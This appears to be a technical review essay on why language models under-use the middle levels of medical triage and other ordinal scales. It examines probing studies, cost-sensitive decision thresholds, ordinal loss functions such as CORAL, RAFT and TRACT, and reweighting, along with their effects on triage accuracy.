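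*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 models on a four-level scale for how strongly evidence supports a medical claim. Probes recovered the level from the models' representations with a median AUROC of 0.72, while the models' stated levels were no better than chance. But most of the signal came from the wording of the claims, and the probes failed on new topics and grading systems. A probe can therefore pick up surface clues rather than a judgement that the model failed to report.

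### The 53-point gap

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report an even larger difference between a model's internal state and its answers. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. In its free-text replies, the model caught 45% of the hazards. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They report the gap as 53 percentage points, the difference between 98% and 45%.

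This subtraction compares a measure of ranking with a detection rate, which also depends on the cut-off. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe was right in 96% of cases and the model in 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Scoring explains part of the remaining gap. The program that scored the replies looked for set phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. An improved version of the program raised the measured share of hazards caught from 45% to 73%.

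The probe could also have separated many of the cases by who wrote them. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Telling these two kinds of text apart would alone give an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the signal may come from vocabulary and style.

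Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of changing a model's internal state to correct missed hazards. The most successful pushed Qwen's internal state towards the pattern seen when it had caught a hazard. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of the 65 that Qwen had caught. Changing sparse-autoencoder features had no effect, and a method for another model, Steerling-8B, lost more correct detections than it gained. These counts cover only hazardous cases, so they do not show whether the changes caused more false alarms.

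Such corrections may work better elsewhere. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that KAPPA, a method that brings a model's answers closer to what probes find inside it, consistently narrowed the gap between the two and improved accuracy.

Basu and colleagues' results do not explain errors at the middle levels, because their test scored only whether a model caught a hazard, and both "call 911" and "call your doctor" counted as catching it. A model that told every patient with an emergency to call a doctor would have had a perfect detection rate, even though it had rated every emergency as less urgent than it was.

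### Do models rely too much on the first complaint?

A model might also misjudge urgency by giving too little weight to some of the evidence. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. Of these, 425 were simulated from hospital records and 50 were written by clinicians. The models chose an Emergency Severity Index level at five points, first after four turns, when the patient had given the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit).

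When the models saw a complete hospital record, their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.59–0.70. In the simulated conversations, it was 0.32–0.47 after four turns and 0.33–0.46 at the end, so the information added after the fourth turn did not help.

In a separate test on 50 conversations, the models and three clinicians could wait for more information before choosing a level. The clinicians usually waited longer, and their kappas were 0.89–0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model.

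Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. Removing the opening turns lowered kappa by up to 0.21 when measured after the first four turns, but by only 0.01–0.09 once the models had the rest of the conversation, perhaps because they could often work out the complaint from later turns. Removing later stretches of the conversation made little difference. Moving the opening to the end brought the final results back to about normal. The models therefore seem to depend on what the complaint is, whether or not it comes first.

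The researchers also measured the probability that four open models gave to the correct level, which fell as the models received more information in the simulated conversations. Srirag and colleagues take this as evidence that the models extract relevant details but fail to combine them. The models might also have become more certain of answers that were already wrong. For Gemma 4 31B, the typical probability of the correct level fell to about a sixth of its starting value, while its kappa barely changed (0.47 to 0.46).

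Anchoring on the complaint does not explain why a model would skip the middle of a scale. All six models mostly assigned levels 2 and 3. They rated many level 1 patients, the most urgent group, as less urgent than they were, and raised many milder cases to levels 2 and 3, including cases from level 4, which is a middle level. A complaint such as abdominal pain rarely shows by itself whether a patient needs a lifesaving intervention or no tests at all, so a model that relies mainly on the complaint has little basis for choosing either end of the scale.

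## Can skipping the middle be a choice about costs?

A system can judge urgency well and still assign no cases to the middle level, if missing an emergency is much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. A patient who is probably a middle case may also have a real chance of being an emergency, and it can make sense to treat them as one. Estimating how likely each level is and choosing what to do are separate steps, and only the second depends on how bad each mistake would be. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

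### The rule for two actions

Suppose the only choice is whether to send a patient to an emergency department. Let p be the probability that the patient has an emergency, c_FP the cost of an unnecessary referral (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a missed emergency (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Sending the patient costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and not sending the patient costs p × c_FN. Sending is cheaper when

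p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The cost ratio, c_FN divided by c_FP, is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. If it is ten, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%. Referring eleven patients at that risk would lead to ten unnecessary referrals and catch one emergency, and the ten referrals together are as bad as missing the emergency. A ratio of one puts the cut-off at 50%, and a ratio of one tenth puts it at 91%.

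Two doctors can therefore agree that a patient has a 20% chance of an emergency and still give different advice. A doctor who uses a ratio of ten sends the patient, but one who uses a ratio of two does not, because the cut-off is then 33%.

### Adding a middle level

With three levels, there are six possible errors, each with its own cost. For the Nigerian fever test, Gabriel and Olawuyi propose these costs in their "balanced" scenario:

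| True level | Answer: treat here | Answer: refer today | Answer: refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Take a patient with a 20% chance of belonging at "treat here", 50% at "refer today" and 30% at "refer now". The expected costs of the three answers are:

- treat here: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.5
- refer today: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.6
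- refer now: 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6

"Refer now" carries the least expected harm, although "refer today" is the most likely level. A test that scores agreement with the gold label would probably count "refer now" as over-triage.

The two-action rule also sets the border between the two upper levels. Answering "refer now" instead of "refer today" raises the cost by 2 for any patient who is not an emergency (3 instead of 1, or 2 instead of 0) and lowers it by 8 for one who is. The cut-off is 2/(2 + 8), so "refer today" is better only when the chance of an emergency is below 20%. A patient with a 75% chance of being a middle case and a 25% chance of being an emergency should therefore go to hospital now.

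The middle level can still be the best answer under these costs. If an emergency is impossible, "refer today" is best whenever the chance of a middle case is above one in six. The middle level goes unused only if the model can never get its estimate of the chance of an emergency below 20% for patients who are too ill to treat at the clinic. Never choosing it can then be the correct policy given the model's limited information, but a blood test or a few more questions could make "refer today" the best answer for some patients.

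Costs can rule out some other middle actions completely. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) consider a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat straight away. Testing is the best choice only when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds, which move closer together as the test becomes riskier or less informative. If the thresholds meet, the doctor should never order the test.

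A simplified calculation can also undervalue the middle action. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the classic derivation recommends too little testing because it treats every test result as either positive or negative. The triage cost table above has a similar weakness because it has no separate entry for the value of what a clinician learns by examining the patient again at a same-day visit.

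### Do these costs explain the fever-test results?

These costs fit Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers fairly well. It answered "refer now" for all 100 emergencies, 51 of the 60 middle cases and at most 19 of the mild ones, so at least 59% of those patients were emergencies. If Claude could not tell them apart, sending them all to hospital had the lowest cost. Its "treat here" answers, for 21 mild cases and 4 middle ones, had a total cost of 20, and changing all 25 to "refer today" would have raised that to 21.

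The same costs do not explain why Llama 3.3 70B skipped the middle. It answered "treat here" for 31 mild cases and 21 middle ones, for a total cost of 105. Answering "refer today" for all 52 would have cost only 31.

Even Claude's results do not show that it weighed the costs. The prompt asked only for a decision and a one-sentence reason, so Claude may have chosen the higher level by default, which happened to suit this cost table. We would need its probabilities as well as its answers to tell which it did.

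Gabriel and Olawuyi report that Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest average cost in the balanced scenario, at 1.86 per patient compared with 1.91 for Claude. But their printed costs give 0.91–1.00 for Llama and 0.71–0.90 for Claude, so Claude should come first. (The ranges cover both levels to which the models could have raised the mild cases.)

Their other two scenarios show that the best use of the middle level depends heavily on the costs. When missed emergencies are extremely expensive, a program that always answers "refer now", and so never uses the middle level, beats all three models. When unnecessary referrals are expensive, Llama 3.1 8B comes first at 1.31, and a program that always answers "refer today", the middle level, is just behind at 1.33.

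The right choice also depends on how common emergencies are. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability when a condition becomes rarer but looks the same in the patients who have it. Suppose a patient's symptoms imply a 30% chance of an emergency in a test where half the patients have emergencies. In a clinic where only 2% do, the same symptoms imply a chance of about 0.9%. With the costs above, "refer now" would be the right answer in the test but not in the clinic.

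### What happens when researchers state the costs?

Yamin and colleagues separated probabilities from decisions in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (July 2026), using the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. They tested two models each from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) and DeepSeek (V4 Pro and V4 Flash). They ran each model at three reasoning settings, for a total of 18 configurations.

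In one chat, the researchers asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs. In another, they asked for a yes-or-no decision about going to an emergency department. They then found the probability cut-off that best reproduced each model's decisions and converted it to a cost ratio. A model whose decision is usually yes when its probability is above 9%, for example, behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

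The models ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.95–0.99 in the main analysis. A rule combining each model's probabilities with a single cost ratio generally reproduced 80–100% of its decisions. When the prompt did not mention costs, the implied ratios reflected a moderate to strong preference for safety, and they differed between reasoning settings of the same model. Someone who switches to a newer model or a faster setting may therefore unintentionally change the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms.

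The researchers also stated seven cost ratios in the prompt, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed them closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios with reasoning off. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially when the ratio was extreme. Giving the cut-off itself, such as "at least 0.09", worked about as well as giving the costs.

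With a ratio of five or ten, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending more of the other patients to hospital. Lowering a cut-off normally produces more false alarms, except when all the patients between the old and new cut-offs are emergencies. So the prompt may have made the decisions more consistent as well as more cautious.

### How far does this explain errors in the middle?

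The results are good evidence that costs affect which patients the models send to an emergency department, but much weaker evidence about the middle levels, because the models only made a yes-or-no decision about emergency care. A model could follow every stated ratio and still fail to distinguish a patient who needs a doctor tomorrow from one who can wait three weeks.

The main analysis also leaves out the hardest cases, the 384 of the original 960 case variants for which physicians accepted either "24–48 hours" or "emergency now". The remaining 576 include 64 emergencies, all from the two patients described earlier, one with asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, so the high AUROC is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

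In a second analysis, Yamin and colleagues put the 384 borderline variants back, counted them as emergencies, and added 288 textbook variants, many of them clear emergencies. AUROC fell to 0.88–0.94 for the models with high reasoning, even though the textbook emergencies should have made the task easier. The models still ranked the cases well, but they did worse near the border between a middle level and the top one. Part of the fall may come from the labels, since an emergency department was only one of two acceptable answers for the borderline patients.

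A high cut-off does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's mistakes either. The tool reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, yet it caught fewer emergencies than a cut-off on GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught at the same false-alarm rate. The tool's undisclosed instructions might explain some of this gap. The tool also sent the Bell's palsy patient to hospital more often than the asthma patient. If the asthma patient is more likely to be having an emergency, no weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms can justify that.

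Most of the models were also poorly calibrated, which makes their implied cost ratios hard to interpret. Suppose a model refers patients once it estimates a 30% chance of an emergency, but only 10% of patients with that estimate have one. The 30% threshold implies a cost ratio of about 2.3, while the true risk of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 9. A hospital could avoid relying on the model's stated probabilities by choosing the cut-off from cases that its own doctors have reviewed.

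### Models that do not follow the costs

Older and smaller models often fail to apply costs correctly. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models rate 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes. They varied the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm, and worded this ratio in three ways. The models shifted towards "high" as missed cases became more costly, and towards "low" as false alarms did, in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording.

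Both successes came from the larger models with the original wording, which described "the cost of a false negative". When Liu and colleagues instead described a missed diagnosis as a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert", the larger Qwen model moved towards "low" as the number rose, the opposite of what the instruction required. Without any stated costs, all four models leaned towards "high", wrongly giving that rating to 51–72% of the patients without diabetes. A model that misapplies the costs when told them probably did not arrive at this default by weighing them, even though the default looks cautious.

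A model's decision can even contradict the probability it has just given. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small Gemma and Qwen models for a probability and a decision in the same reply. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions went against the two-action rule. The stated probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs, even though the evidence was the same. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to 5–8% for three of the models, but the others still made many.

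Asking a model what its priorities are does not help much. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. Cost ratios inferred from their behaviour matched 61–82% of their decisions, while the ratios the models reported matched only 24–58%.

Some of those models deferred almost every time, so they overused a middle action rather than skipping it. Costs could justify this too. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 10 and deferring 0.5, deferring is best for any probability of disease between 5% and 50%. If deferring costs more than about 0.91, it is never best. But the models deferred less often when the prompt included a probability, even when that probability was their own estimate, which a fixed set of costs would not explain.

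### What about people who have to ration care?

If every patient in the waiting room is marked "refer now", a nurse with one free bed can't tell from the labels who should have it. On this view, a scale whose middle level is never used fails at its purpose of setting priorities, whatever the expected costs for each patient. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, a study of simulated mass-casualty events, warns that over-triage can overwhelm hospitals and delay treatment for those who need it immediately.

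The objection exposes a flaw in the cost table, which assigns the same cost to each unnecessary referral however many there are. Claude marked at least 151 of the 200 fever patients "refer now". Suppose the hospital could see only 100 of these patients immediately and chose them at random. About 66 of the 100 emergencies would be seen immediately and 34 would wait. If each delay costs 8, as in the table, the total cost rises by about 270, or roughly 5 for each unnecessary referral.

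Adding that cost can make the middle level the best choice again. For the patient in the worked example, "refer today" has the lowest cost if an unnecessary immediate referral costs 3.5 more than an unnecessary same-day one, instead of 2 more. The right cut-off therefore depends on how full the hospital is, so a policy that skips the middle level on a quiet morning may be wrong if the hospital has filled up by evening. Singh, Shah and Vickers give a method for calculating how much of a model's benefit remains when resources are limited in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*.

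But using the middle level helps only if the model can tell which patients belong there. If Claude could not distinguish the 51 middle cases from the 100 emergencies, forcing it to use "refer today" more often would delay some emergencies without improving the order of the queue. If it could distinguish them, its single answer left out information that the hospital needed. Reporting a probability alongside the level would preserve that information. A nurse could then see that, of two patients marked "refer now", one had a 90% chance of an emergency and the other 25%.

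Patients at a middle level also need to be rechecked. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) modeled a queue in which giving urgent patients more priority made new lower-priority patients wait longer if their level stayed fixed. When patients who got worse could move up a level, the same change could shorten waits for both groups. Rechecking makes it less dangerous to put a patient in the middle.

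Skipping the middle levels is easier to justify for a chatbot advising one person at home, because it doesn't have to rank patients in a queue and can't recheck someone who closes the app. But if enough people follow its advice, unnecessary trips to the hospital will still make other patients wait longer, and the people making those trips can't see those patients.

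## Does training on the order of the levels fix it?

A prompt can state how serious each mistake is. Developers can also build this into training, so that the model learns that rating a level 5 case as level 4 is a smaller error than rating it as level 1. Methods that do this usually improve average scores, but there is very little evidence that they help a language model recognise the middle levels, and some can make it default to the central level.

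### Why ordinary training ignores the order

Developers adapt a language model to a rating task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on cases with known levels. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and a formula called a loss turns those probabilities into a penalty. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −log p(gold label)

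This formula uses only the probability of the correct level. Suppose a case belongs at level 5 on a scale from 1 (least urgent) to 5 (most urgent). If a model gives level 5 a probability of 60%, its loss is −log(0.6), or about 0.51. The loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to level 4, which might mean a slightly longer wait, or to level 1, which might send the patient home. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two different sets of probabilities both have a loss of −log(0.5).

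A model can still learn the order from its examples. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* that cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. With enough examples, a model would therefore learn that emergencies are more easily confused with level 4 than with level 1. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) found that models trained with cross-entropy predicted numbers from tables of data as well as traditional methods did. An order-aware loss should help most when there are too few examples to learn the order.

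Factors other than the loss also affect which levels a model favours. Kanatov and colleagues trained two small models on the same bug reports with nearly the same settings, but the models ended up with opposite patterns.

### Penalties that grow with distance

One family of methods replaces the choice between five levels with four yes-or-no questions: is the case above level 1, above level 2, above level 3, above level 4? For a level 3 case, the correct answers are yes, yes, no, no. CORAL, which *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (2019) introduced, gives each case a single score s and compares it with a threshold θ for each question:

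P(level > k) = σ(s − θ_k)

The function σ converts any number to a probability. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for the four questions, and the model's answer is one plus the number of questions with a "yes" probability of at least 50%. This works like the earlier severity estimate with cut-offs, except that the model learns the cut-offs during training. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) uses the same structure, with nine cut-offs, to place sentences from literature on a ten-level scale.

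CORN, from *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021), asks each question only about cases that have passed the one before. It then multiplies the probabilities:

P(level > 3) = P(level > 1) × P(level > 2, given > 1) × P(level > 3, given > 2)

Each extra factor can only lower the result, so the model can never assign a case a higher probability of being above level 3 than of being above level 2. CORN can also weight the evidence differently at each border, while CORAL uses one score for all of them. That could matter for the Emergency Severity Index, where some borders separate degrees of danger and others separate amounts of work. But CORN has fewer training cases for the later questions.

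A second family penalises probability according to how far it is from the correct level. The earth mover's distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the model's prediction into the right answer. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2016) uses a squared version:

loss = Σ_k (F(k) − G(k))²

F(k) is the total probability the model gives to level k and all levels below it, and G(k) is the same total for the correct answer. *NIMA* (2017) applied a closely related loss to image quality ratings.

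The ordinal log-loss multiplies the penalty on each wrong level k by its distance from the correct level y:

loss = −Σ_k |k − y|^α log(1 − p_k)

A larger α increases the penalty for distant errors. Soft labels have a similar effect by changing the target. With a typical setting, the formula in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) turns a level 3 label into 50% level 3, 18% each for levels 2 and 4, and 7% each for levels 1 and 5. *AttentionDep* (2025) trains a model of depression severity on soft labels.

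Lukasik and colleagues designed regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) for language models that write their answer as a number. RAFT takes the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and penalises its squared distance from the correct one:

loss = (y − Σ_k k × p_k)²

*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) extends this to models that write out their reasoning before giving a score, and adds an ordinary cross-entropy loss for the reasoning and the score.

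Number-token losses are a smaller change, because developers add them to cross-entropy only where the model writes a digit. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes two versions, one that uses the same squared error as RAFT and one that uses the earth mover's distance without squaring.

The table returns to the level 5 case, with 60% of the probability on the correct level.

| Loss | Other 40% on level 4 | Other 40% on level 1 |
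|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.51 | 2.04 |
| Squared earth mover's distance | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ordinal log-loss (α = 1) | 0.51 | 2.04 |
| RAFT | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Number-token loss (earth mover's version) | 0.40 | 1.60 |

The rows use different units, so values can only be compared within a row. All the order-aware losses penalise the distant error more, RAFT by a factor of 16 and the others by a factor of 4.

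Reinforcement learning can also use the distance between levels. The model produces many answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A reward of 1 for the exact level and 0 for anything else ignores the order, because every wrong level gets the same reward. A reward of −(answer − y)², where y is the correct level, falls as the answer gets further from y.

### How these losses can create a central default

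Suppose that a model knows nothing about a case and that all five levels are equally common. Any strategy will be right 20% of the time, but the average errors differ:

| Strategy | Average error, in levels | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Pick a level at random | 1.6 | 4 |
| Always answer 1, or always answer 5 | 2.0 | 6 |

A model that always answers 3 has half the squared error of one that guesses at random, even though it has learned nothing about the patient. Using negative squared error as the reward would therefore teach a model to answer 3 when it is uncertain.

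Some losses have this effect more strongly than others. The next table shows the probabilities that minimise each loss when the model has no information.

| Loss | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, yes-or-no questions or squared earth mover's distance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Soft labels, as above | 19% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Ordinal log-loss (α = 1) | 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
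| Earth mover's distance without squaring | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The losses in the first row train the model to give accurate probabilities. The ordinal log-loss trains it to give the end levels zero probability, although 40% of the cases belong there. The unsquared earth mover's distance trains it to put all the probability on level 3. In practice, number-token losses also include cross-entropy, which pulls the probabilities back towards the true ones.

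Even when a model's probabilities are accurate, converting them to a single level can make it default to the middle. If five levels are equally common and the model has no information about a case, the probabilities that the case is above levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 80, 60, 40 and 20%. CORAL counts how many of these are at least 50% and adds one, which gives level 3.

The same thing happens when the model has some information about the patient. Suppose the true probabilities are 10% for level 2, 20% for level 3, 30% for level 4 and 40% for level 5. Level 5 is the most likely, but the average is 4, and CORAL also predicts 4. For 100 patients like this, predicting 4 is right 30 times, with an average error of 0.8 levels, while predicting 5 is right 40 times, with an average error of 1.0. Predicting 4 is closer on average but misses all 40 level 5 emergencies. It also raises recall at level 4 without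 any gain in skill.

RAFT can produce the opposite pattern. Lukasik and colleagues point out that a mixture of the lowest and highest values can match any average in between. A model that gives a level 3 case a 50% chance of level 1 and a 50% chance of level 5 has an average of 3 and therefore a loss of zero. A hospital that used the average would get the right level, but one that used the most likely level would get a 1 or a 5. The cross-entropy term in TRACT discourages this because it requires some probability on the correct score.

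Kandel (2026), in *Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss*, measured central defaults directly. She trained small neural networks on data about wines, with seven levels of quality, and abalone (sea snails), with seven levels of age. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa and the share of cases from the two lowest and two highest levels that a network put at the central level.

| Loss | White wine: kappa | White wine: put at centre | Abalone: kappa | Abalone: put at centre |
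|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.530 | 33% | 0.693 | 10% |
| Ordinal log-loss | 0.568 | 25% | 0.731 | 11% |
| Soft labels | 0.577 | 23% | 0.717 | 8% |
| Kandel's loss | 0.594 | 14% | 0.735 | 6% |

On the abalone data, the ordinal log-loss improved kappa without reducing the central default. The default rose by one point, which is within the variation between training runs. An order-aware loss can also reduce such a default, as it did on the white wine data, so this trap does not always occur.

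Networks may default to the middle level because they favour common levels. This fits Kandel's results better than her own explanation, which blames cross-entropy on the grounds that the middle level has the lowest expected distance from the truth. Cross-entropy does not measure distance. In the abalone data, where the levels are about equally common, the network trained with cross-entropy put only 10% of these cases at the centre.

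Kandel's own loss adds a penalty for central answers when the true level is near an end. A stricter version cut the default to the centre on the abalone data from 10% to 0.1%. This drop does not mean that the network found the right level instead, since Kandel notes that on the white wine data the probability did not necessarily move to the correct extreme. The stricter version adds no penalty for answers on the far side of the centre, such as sending an emergency patient home in triage. Her measure also counts only cases near the ends, so it cannot show whether the networks recognised the cases that belonged in the middle.

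### What the language model experiments found

The most detailed experiments are about grading text. Chiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 100,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote and scored from 1 to 5. They compared the models' scores with reference scores on four other sets of answers. Mistral's average correlation with the reference scores was 0.557 after ordinary training and 0.650 after training with TRACT. Llama improved by a similar amount.

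Most of TRACT's improvement comes from using the average score instead of the single score the model wrote. When Chiang and colleagues trained Mistral with cross-entropy on the same reasoning texts as TRACT, the correlation was 0.521. Averaging raised it to 0.617, and the new loss added only another 0.033. A triage system has to choose one level, so it would lose some of the detail that an average preserves.

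*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a TRACT model further with reinforcement learning. A reward for exact scores raised the correlation from 0.632 to 0.641, while a reward based on squared error raised it only to 0.634, so grading the reward by distance was not enough on its own. This is probably because most of the model's attempts already gave the right score, and those attempts all received the same reward whether the model was 80% or 90% sure.

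REAL instead bases the reward on the model's average score. If the correct score is 5, an average of 4.99 earns more than 4.70, although both lead to an answer of 5. This raised the correlation to 0.679 and cut the average error from 0.81 to 0.70 levels. For the larger Qwen3 32B, the correlation rose from 0.626 after RAFT to 0.710.

These gains are real, but they do not show that the models recognised more of the middle scores. Correlation is unaffected by compression or by the uniform shifts seen in the essay grading. A grader that compressed every score into the range from 2.5 to 3.5 could have a perfect correlation without ever giving a 1 or a 5. The lower average error shows that the scores moved closer to the reference overall, but not which levels improved.

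*Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* suggests that training on the order of the levels can bring a model's predictions closer to the correct level while making fewer of them exactly right. The paper trained BERT, a small language model, on tasks that included Amazon reviews and film sentiment. Loss functions that account for the order of the levels improved the measures of distance but lowered F1, which gives no credit for near misses. The paper therefore proposes combining cross-entropy with ordinal log-loss.

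The results for number-token losses come from tasks less like triage. *HouseholdBench* (2026) found that adding such a loss to ordinary fine-tuning improved predictions of numbers and probabilities in questions about households' finances and used about 1% more computation. *SPR-RAFT* adapts RAFT to quantities such as the length of a clinical trial. Unlike levels on a four-level urgency scale, the answers in both cases can take many values, and a close answer is nearly as good as the right one.

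### Rare levels and reweighting

An order-aware loss does not remove a model's incentive to favour common levels.

In *MHDash* (2026), a test of mental health assistants, two fine-tuned models recognised 83% and 91% of the moderate-risk cases, while general language models recognised 22–57%. The higher scores may not show that training helps models judge a middle level, because moderate risk was common in the training data and the same two models recognised none of the suicide attempts. *MHDash* attributes both results to overfitting to the common cases. The percentages also suggest that the test had only about 23 moderate-risk cases.

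The usual remedy is to give rare levels more weight, often in inverse proportion to their frequency. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) tested this on Reddit posts labelled for depression severity. Of the 706 test posts, 513 had minimal signs of depression, 58 mild, 79 moderate and 56 severe. With inverse weights, a severe post counts about nine times as much as a minimal one.

Chen had language models mark which of nine symptoms each post showed, then trained a statistical model that used the order of the severity levels to predict a post's level from those marks. Using the order helped little until the rare levels were given more weight, which raised the quadratic weighted kappa from about 0.16 to 0.42–0.45. The weighted model missed 14–26 of the 56 severe posts. Counting the symptoms, with cut-offs chosen to maximise kappa, gave a higher kappa (0.49–0.53) but missed 43–49 of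 the severe posts. Neither kappa nor the number of missed severe posts shows how the mild and moderate posts were classified.

The labels in this dataset are doubtful. When Chen rated a sample without seeing the labels, the ratings agreed with them only weakly (kappa = 0.20), and 13 of the 25 posts labelled severe seemed to contain nothing about depression.

Weights also distort a model's probabilities. A model with no information about one of these posts should assign it an 8% chance of being severe, but with inverse weights it would learn to assign 25%. Weighting severe posts nine times as heavily has much the same effect as deciding that missing one is nine times as bad. That can be the right choice, but a hospital should make it deliberately, because the weighting moves the cut-offs without improving the ranking of the cases.

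### Have researchers tried this on urgency scales?

No study described here isolates how an order-aware loss affects a large language model's recall at the middle levels of an urgency scale.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this in *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa*. They trained a small language model on sequences of Reddit posts at four levels: indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. Half of the training loss was CORAL, an ordinal loss, and the other half combined cross-entropy with a loss that emphasises rare and difficult cases. The model's kappa was 0.469, compared with 0.433 for the better of two other systems.

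But those systems also had different architectures. Yang and colleagues tested other parts of their model by removing them, but they never removed the CORAL loss, so its effect is unknown. The model's macro-F1, the plain average of F1 over the four levels, was also slightly higher than the other system's (0.509 against 0.491), but its F1 was lower when each level was weighted by its number of cases (0.487 against 0.503). This suggests that the model did better than the other system on rare levels and worse on common ones.

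Adding data made a much larger difference. The original dataset had 3,536 examples of ideation and 348 of attempts. Yang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase posts from the rarest level and also collected several thousand new examples. Kappa rose from 0.241 to 0.469. However, they tested the second model on the enlarged dataset. If a post was in the training data and its paraphrase was in the test data, part of the improvement would come from recognising the post.

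*CRS-Triage* (2026) provides the clearest test of a loss on emergency triage, using hospital records from MIMIC. Its system leaves the least certain cases unrated, and its loss penalises under-triage more than over-triage. Replacing this loss with a standard one raised the average triage penalty from 0.208 to 0.258 on the 80% of cases that the system rated, but barely changed macro-F1 over all cases. Increasing the penalty for under-triage reduced under-triage and increased over-triage. The loss therefore seems to have moved the cut-offs, and there is no sign that it made the levels easier to tell apart.

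Another triage system did improve at the middle level. The model in *Multimodal Attention-based Deep Learning for Emergency Triage with Electronic Health Records* (2026) sorts patients into green, yellow and red zones, with red the most urgent. It rated 1,157 yellow patients as green, compared with 1,375 for an earlier system, and also rated fewer yellow patients as red. It under-triaged about as many red patients as the earlier system (385 against 380), so the better results for yellow patients did not come from rating more red patients too low. But the comparison is between two complete systems, so it does not show that an order-aware loss would have the same effect.

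Taken together, the experiments show that order-aware training can bring a language model's scores closer to reference scores, and that reweighting can help a model find rare severe cases. The evidence that either method improves recall at the middle levels is weaker, because it consists of correlations, kappas and average errors, all of which can improve while the model gets no better at those levels.

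Training on hospital records would also teach a model the mistakes in them. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) cites a study of US emergency visits by Sax and colleagues, which found that nurses under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients. Every loss described here rewards a model for matching the recorded level. If the nurse's level was too low, an order-aware loss would penalise the correct answer, and the penalty would grow with the size of the nurse's mistake.

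## Do prompts, calibration and comparisons fix it?

A hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial model, but it can change the question it asks and decide how to use the answer. Few experiments have measured how such changes affect judgments at the middle levels.

### Correcting a preference for certain labels

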